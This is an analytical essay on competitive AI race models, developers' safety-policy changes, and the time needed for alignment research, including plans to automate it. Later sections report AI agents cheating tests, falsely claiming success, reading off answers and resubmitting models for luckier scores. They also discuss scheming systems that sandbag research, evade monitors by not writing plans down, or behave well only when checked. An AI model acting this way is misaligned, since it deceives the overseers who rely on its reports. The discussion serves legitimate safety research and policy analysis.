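*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

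Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

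*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with *d* as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win.

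| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Doubling a developer's lead does as much good as halving the enmity between competitors. This supports the argument that careful companies should build a lead, but it also means a lead long enough between two friendly companies could be much too short between hostile countries.

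The formula gives the safest result the race allows. If the second team took no precautions, the leader in the first row would have to cut its own safety from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay ahead. A leader therefore has to consider how reckless its rival is as well as how close it is.

A race can be less dangerous when the rivals are level than when one is slightly behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the danger rises when the trailing state catches up. But if they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, that state cuts corners because it can't win any other way, and the danger falls once it catches up.

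### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table below applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
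| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, chooses its precautions for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, it cuts precautions to stay in contention, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to do the same. In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, but whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters.

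This is awkward for supporters of pacing, because some of their proposals, such as publishing figures on computing power, would tell companies more about their rivals. But companies also need that information to check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but have more reason to cut corners on safety when they learn they are close.

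Adding teams to an AI race usually makes it more dangerous. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than skimping on precautions does. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race riskier. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed.

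In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with only a few developers, although it is unclear from the model whether four is few enough.

### Why the danger may not deter racers

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would keep racing however bad the possible disaster if everyone would suffer from it equally. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same disaster whether it deploys first or waits, so only the benefit of being first affects its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that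 this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that above a certain number of companies, each one keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

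The cancellation is exact only if one company's restraint doesn't change the chance of disaster. In the earlier example with two developers, that chance was 30% if one raced and 40% if both did, so a developer that slowed down made itself a little safer. If restraint lowers the chance enough, a worse disaster becomes a reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

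Buterin's worry about companies that each believe they are the careful one also applies here. Such a company has an even stronger reason to race than it does in Tan's model, because it thinks a disaster is less likely if it wins.

### How much of the pressure comes from rivalry

Companies would have some reason to hurry even without competitors, since profits are worth more the sooner they arrive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this incentive from the effects of competition. It models three developers from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

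Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. He measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. The required reduction is the sum of three parts.

| Source of pressure | Required reduction in hazard per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Impatience, because later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
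| Shared danger, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| The contest, because arriving earlier improves the odds of winning a commercial prize | 7.5% |

These add up to about 8.3%. A common rule that set the pace for all three developers would leave only the 0.25%, because the industry as a whole bears all of the hazard to its own business and one developer wins the prize no matter how fast they go.

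| | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. But the two effects of competition multiply each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which effect is removed first. If developers first have to count all the hazard from their own research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

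Gan inferred the 7.5% rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing developers put half their computing power into capabilities research and then making the contest strong enough to produce that result. The calculation shows how strong rivalry must be for well-informed developers to go that fast despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. Developers who think the danger is small need much less rivalry to go that fast. If they put the chance of catastrophe below about 12%, impatience and shared danger are enough to explain the speed without any contest. The companies may be racing partly because their leaders are more optimistic than the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75% estimate.

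In these calculations, safety research always gets 5% of a developer's computing power, so competition reduces the time available for safety research rather than its share of computing power. Gan also raised the safety share to 25% for everyone. The racing developers responded by putting 75% of their computing power into capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it was 4%. The developers' response is somewhat exaggerated because they lose nothing in the model by taking computing power away from customers.

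In September 2026, the four leading American developers, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. According to Gan's model, the accord could reduce the danger but would not slow the race.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if the agencies were maximizing their combined profits.

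In the same model, the developer may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full value of that work. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures that more training data can reduce. So the model supports the view that competition improves safety, but mainly when the competition is among companies that use AI, not those that build it. Even a developer that spends more on safety than is most profitable may still spend too little for the public.

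Tsoy's results are the opposite of those of Armstrong and colleagues, mainly because the two papers make different assumptions about who bears the losses from a failure. A travel agency bears the losses from its own mistakes, while a disaster from powerful AI hurts everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. When someone uses AI to make fake nude images, for example, much of the harm falls on the victim.

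Companies have more reason to do safety work that their customers notice than to protect outsiders or prepare for disasters that may never happen. Liability could change this by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Tan finds that a large enough private penalty would remove the reason to deploy too early. However, no court could collect that penalty after an existential disaster.

Who competes with whom may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of developers who each compete only with the developers they are connected to. When everyone had a similar number of connections, unsafe development spread even in some conditions where safe development would have been better for all. It spread much less when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and regulators could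 then influence the whole population through those few. But the leading AI companies all compete directly with one another, so their race is probably more like the first case.

### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

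A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had done so, multiplied by a maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set that maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair.

People chose Unsafe more often than Safe in all three groups, 64% of the time at the lowest maximum and 56% at each of the two higher ones. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

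The maximum risk mattered so little partly because, under the game's rules, a single Unsafe choice can greatly raise a player's expected payoff when the two players are level. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each gets 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player's expected payoff is about 99 units.

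Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs and found that the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of what people did. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one version of the analysis and by 27% in another. Only the 34% estimate is statistically significant. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being behind did not have this effect. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that some of them are due to chance.

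Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Some might have chosen Unsafe anyway, since it paid more in each round. A setback also hurt only the winner, while the disasters in most race models hurt everyone. The experiment gives better evidence of how shortcuts spread, since people were much less willing to be careful once their rival had stopped being careful.

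### The companies' record

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

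Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people used to cover in a week, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. The testers' accounts are better evidence than the number of days because the testers named competition as the cause, but they were anonymous and described only one company.

Some companies' safety rules let them change their safeguards in response to competitors. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must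 first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The clauses are direct evidence that companies think a rival's conduct can justify weaker safeguards, but they don't show that any company has weakened its safeguards for this reason. Anthropic reasons much as Tan does, that restraint achieves little if the danger is coming anyway. If every developer had such a clause and used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

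Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its binding commitment to pause is the clearest case of competition changing a safety policy. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors went ahead at full speed. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic had other reasons too, including the difficulty of telling whether a model had reached a dangerous level and the lack of government action.

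Although a company might blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make for financial reasons, Anthropic's explanation fits what the models predict. It was also embarrassing to give, since the company had hoped its policy would make rivals more careful. The change weakened a promise about future AI models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was doing less safety research. The new policy also required the company to publish regular risk reports.

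Several delays are evidence that competition doesn't always crowd out safety work. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a publicly downloadable model to run more safety tests. Anthropic has now also delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

Competition doesn't prevent every delay, but most of the delays were short, and the longest did not work out well commercially for Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until the following March. A company that remembers this might be less willing to hold back a model again.

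Resignations are harder to interpret. Tan cites safety researchers who left OpenAI and other leading laboratories in 2024 over concerns that commercial schedules were taking priority over safety. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter about how hard it is to act on one's values under pressure. He didn't single out competition with other AI companies.

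People who resign know more about a company than outsiders do, but employees who are satisfied with its safety work have no reason to write a public letter. A company with no rivals would also still face commercial pressure from investors who wanted revenue, and it might still release models too early. The resignations and the shorter tests fit the idea that competition crowds out safety work, but only the statements that name rivals as the cause directly support it.

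### When only careful companies adopt safety methods

Competition might also turn good safety research into a disadvantage for the companies that use it. Suppose a careful company is two months ahead of a reckless one. The careful company's next model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the reckless company's has a 40% chance. Researchers discover a safeguard that would halve the danger but takes three months to apply. If only the careful company uses it, the reckless company finishes its model first, and the chance that the first dangerous model causes a disaster rises from 20% to 40%.

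The damage could grow, because investors favor the leader and recursive self-improvement could make its lead last. People who make this argument conclude that safety research does little good unless laws make everyone adopt the results, and that more money and people should go into getting such laws passed.

The argument depends on how much time the safeguard takes. If it took one month instead of three, the careful company would keep its lead, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10%. Many methods, such as filters for dangerous training data, take even less time. So far, companies with quite different attitudes to safety have had models of similar capability, which suggests that being careful has not slowed companies down much.

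A law can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented, so research is useful even if its results spread only after lawmakers act. The argument about competition is more convincing as a guide to which research to do than as a reason not to do it. A method that takes a company a few days to apply may do more good than a better one that takes three months, because reckless companies might adopt it too.

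Even universal adoption would not always solve the problem. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy dangerous versions they would otherwise have left alone, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the danger. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the overall risk. This point comes at a lower level of safety when the states are more hostile, because such states were already more willing to take the risk.

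The models differ on how rivals respond when a careful company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a smaller effect. If one of three developers slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their capabilities research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Gan also shows that with a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to a little restraint.

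### What would settle the question

To tell whether competition crowds out safety work, outsiders would need records of how long the company tested each major model, which tests it skipped, how much computing power it used for safety, and how close the nearest rival was. If companies test less when a rival is close than when they are well ahead, competition is probably the cause. If testing gets shorter regardless of what rivals do, automation or pressure from investors is a better explanation. Embedded evaluators could collect much of this information, if the companies let them publish it.

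The existing experiment did not test the main claim of the race models. A better experiment could test it by giving some players a rival and letting others develop alone, with the same rewards for each step, and by making one player's disaster hurt everyone.

Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using new models for research will be a small real-world test of whether a developer can protect time for safety while competing. If the company keeps or lengthens the wait after a rival releases a better model, that will be evidence that it can. If the company shortens the wait and cites the rival as the reason, the case for common rules will be stronger.

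## How much time does the research need?

The four views allow very different amounts of time for safety research. If safety research can keep up inside competing companies, it needs little more time than they already give it. Supporters of pacing want to add from a few months to a year or two. A leader that uses its lead for safety research would have only months and would rely on AI to do years of work in that time. Supporters of an international halt think the research needs many years, possibly decades. Much of this disagreement is about how much of the work AI can do and whether people could trust the results.

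### The time available

The latest forecasts leave little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

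They changed their forecast because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR tracked an index that combines many test scores. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. With other assumptions about how hard the tests are, that ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

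If AI caused about 80% of the extra speed, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the figure is below 1.45. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index could rise quickly while AI improves more slowly at open-ended research.

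Others think there is even less time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He bases this on how much researchers can learn from current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He doesn't list the problems they would have to solve or say how long each would take.

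Lifland writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, though he doesn't offer a schedule either. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He has taken into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, but considers them nebulous.

Part of the disagreement is about how far the research should reduce the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each extra year of research halves it. Two years would reduce it greatly, to 10%, but getting it below 1% would take six. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about how fast the research goes and still ask for very different amounts of time. They may also have different systems in mind, since Amodei is writing about the next critical levels of capability and Lifland about superintelligence.

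Forecasters can project AI capabilities from years of test scores. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress toward aligning superintelligence, so estimates of the time needed depend on judgments about how hard the problem is. Those judgments could be wrong in either direction. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, even the short leads of today's companies could provide enough time.

### Serial and parallel research

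Some research is parallel, meaning that a laboratory can divide it among as many workers as it has. A hundred researchers can test a hundred ways of filtering training data at the same time. Other research is serial. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding workers doesn't shorten the work. For example, researchers can't study why a safeguard failed until it has failed, and they can't test a repair until they know the cause.

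Suppose a research program would last *T* years without AI, a share *p* of it is serial and stays at the old speed, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. The program then takes

*T* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*) years.

For example, if 40% of a five-year program is serial and AI does the rest 20 times faster, the program still takes 5 × (0.4 + 0.6/20) = 2.15 years. The serial work takes two years and everything else about eight weeks. The table shows how many years the same program takes with other serial shares and speedups.

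| Serial share | Rest 5 times faster | Rest 20 times faster | Rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 2.60 | 2.15 | 2.03 |

If 40% of the work is serial, speeding up the rest 100 times instead of 20 times saves about six weeks. Cutting the serial share to 20% saves almost a year. A company that wants to finish sooner should therefore look for ways to reduce the serial work before it adds more AI researchers.

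More chips don't shorten the chain of experiments either. A bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but they need more time if they want to learn from one set of results before planning the next, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, their study of how well AI chooses experiments.

AI can shorten some serial steps, such as reading the results of an experiment and designing the next one. But other steps take as long as the behavior that researchers want to observe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents develop methods for correcting bad behavior in small models. Each test needed about half an hour of training, so a team could try roughly 150 methods, or 30 per agent, in at most two days. Harder problems may appear only when a model has been working for days.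 If each test took a week, 30 consecutive tests would take about seven months, no matter how many agents worked in parallel.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where researchers get feedback more easily. They suggest training AI to predict results so that researchers run only the most promising experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability on 1,173 experiments in AI development. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the best prediction that random noise allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. That would be too late to help if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

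### The plan to automate safety research

Most plans for finishing in time depend on automated safety research, which is done largely by AI systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical plan.

Developers start with AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents and human researchers then work out how to align a slightly more capable generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If that chance is low enough, the new generation helps align its successor. Humans hand over the main responsibility for this work once the agents are better than humans at every relevant task.

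The hope is that each step from one generation of AI to the next is small enough for the earlier generation to manage. But the steps have to happen in order, because people can't use the third generation to study the fourth until they have good reason to trust the third.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* focuses on one milestone in this process: AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder to reach than an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align an AI researcher, and could then use it to reach aligned superintelligence faster. People could still supervise such a system, perhaps by stepping in only when they see a problem.

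He thinks automation is important because AI will also speed up capabilities research. Suppose dangerous AI and the means to make it safe are each five years away at human speed. If AI makes capabilities research five times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the dangerous systems arrive after one year and the means to make them safe after two and a half years, which is 18 months too late.

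Carlsmith believes people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he worries that people might not be able to check the work, that the systems might scheme, or that developers might not give the project enough time and resources. Alignment is also a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train AI on and few experts to give it feedback.

### Checking work by systems that nobody trusts yet

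According to Carlsmith, some types of research are harder to check than others. The easiest to check is research where people try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary science is harder because people have to interpret the results, but experiments and mathematics usually expose mistakes eventually. Conceptual research is the hardest. It includes questions that people can answer only by thinking about them, such as how future systems might behave. Carlsmith considers humanity's record on such questions much weaker.

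Carlsmith's plan is to automate the first two types and use them to improve ways of checking the third. AI could help people check complicated work by breaking it into smaller pieces, or by having two systems debate whether it is correct. Nobody knows how much these methods can help. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even with AI debates to guide them. But his milestone requires only research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to check than superhuman research.

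People can also ask how trustworthy the source is. A detective might believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would prove very little. Similarly, a method that catches an AI system's honest mistakes might miss errors the system is trying to hide. A scheming system could also deliberately do worse research than it could, and people might never learn what they had missed.

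Developers might get lucky and have systems that don't scheme, or they might detect and prevent scheming. The remaining option is to get good research out of systems that do scheme, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary".

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without any scheming. Training on human approval teaches a system to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so those that remain are the ones people tend to miss. AI also makes errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested would learn from the name that it is in a test.

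Today's models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to become more difficult as people give AI harder tasks.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and a schemer would pass every test, the chance of missing the schemer rises to about 10%. Research agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

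Other sciences recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can rely on the same process, because people might discover the mistake only after a misaligned system has caused a catastrophe.

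Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers have to check AI's work too. If checking is hard, it should slow capabilities research as well as safety research, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But a company can usually repeat a training run that failed because of a bad check, while it might not get a second attempt after a bad check on a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that capabilities researchers more often have a simple score to improve.

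### Experiments with automated safety research

In one experiment, AI made very fast progress on a narrow alignment problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it performs as well as it can.

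Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days, the copies of Claude reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding on tasks they had not used to develop it. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies also tried to cheat. One was supposed to improve a model's judgment of whether code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the answers.

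The experiment by Chen and colleagues covered more kinds of failure. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to correct, including deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. The agents could read earlier research and one another's results, but they were not allowed to use test questions for training, copy answers from a stronger model, or significantly reduce the small models' general ability.

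On all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also ran new groups of agents that started from the human ideas, and these did no better than groups that chose their own direction.

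Another test was closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's safety score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for so little work, but the test covered only ten problems, and people had decided what those problems were and how to measure them.

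The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that their monitor found, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In both experiments, AI did in days what might take people weeks, on problems with a clear score. The experiments don't show how much of the research program consists of such problems. Anthropic expects that checking results could replace finding ideas as the main bottleneck. If people have to do the checking, it becomes part of the serial work.

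### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

AI is improving quickly at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model or expert decided what to try, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

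The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period.

For an unsolved alignment problem, the quality of the final result may matter more than efficiency. An AI researcher that reaches the human level twice as fast saves time only if the human level is good enough. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions, and none used an invented method, as the models mostly tuned or combined existing ones. The models were also worse than people at judging whether a result was significant, since they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much luck had affected the result.

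The problems in this study had an explicit score, which most research on new alignment problems lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though that drop could be due to chance.

Better judgment about experiments would speed up capabilities research as well as safety research, leaving less time for the safety work. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

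AI does less well at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

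Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% only by having researchers discuss their disagreements and then keeping the clearest cases. Before the discussions, agreement was 53%. If experts disagree this often about which proposals are good, developers will have trouble training AI to choose well, and people may also waste time on the wrong research.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play an important role when AI agents create new tests for AI, especially by coming up with ideas. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study gained nothing from human ideas, but those agents already had tests to work toward. People may contribute most by deciding what to measure, after which AI can search for ways to improve the score.

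The pattern also appears outside AI research. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

If models keep this weakness, AI will greatly shorten safety research that has clear goals, and most of the remaining time will go to choosing problems and interpreting evidence. But the weakness might not last, since models have recently improved very quickly at choosing experiments.

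### Whether findings on today's models carry over

Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models than they would have learned during a pause in 2023. But much more capable systems might behave differently, which would make some of what researchers learn now useless or misleading.

Bowkis and colleagues explain that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than themselves. Misalignment in those models is often easy to see because the model writes down its intentions or does something obviously deceptive. A monitor that reads a model's written plans would fail on a system that could plan without writing them down.

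The experiments above give some evidence about smaller jumps. The methods from Chen and colleagues still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had studied, but Anthropic's method did not produce a measurable gain on a production model. Chen's methods may have carried over because the agents had to improve scores on several tests at once. When they optimized for only one, the results didn't generalize. Researchers can therefore make their findings more likely to carry over by having agents improve on several tests, although neither experiment tested a jump nearly as large as the one from today's models to superintelligence.

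Carlsmith suggests directly studying how well training on easier problems carries over to harder ones. If people can check a model's answers at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train it on the first level and test it on the second. Doing well there would be some evidence that the model would also do well on the third. However, a scheming model could behave well where people can check its work and badly where they can't.

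Methods for finding problems may carry over to new models better than particular solutions do. A laboratory that can quickly build a test for a new kind of deception can use that skill on the next model, even if it deceives people in a new way. Chen and colleagues propose training AI to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, using the record of past generations.

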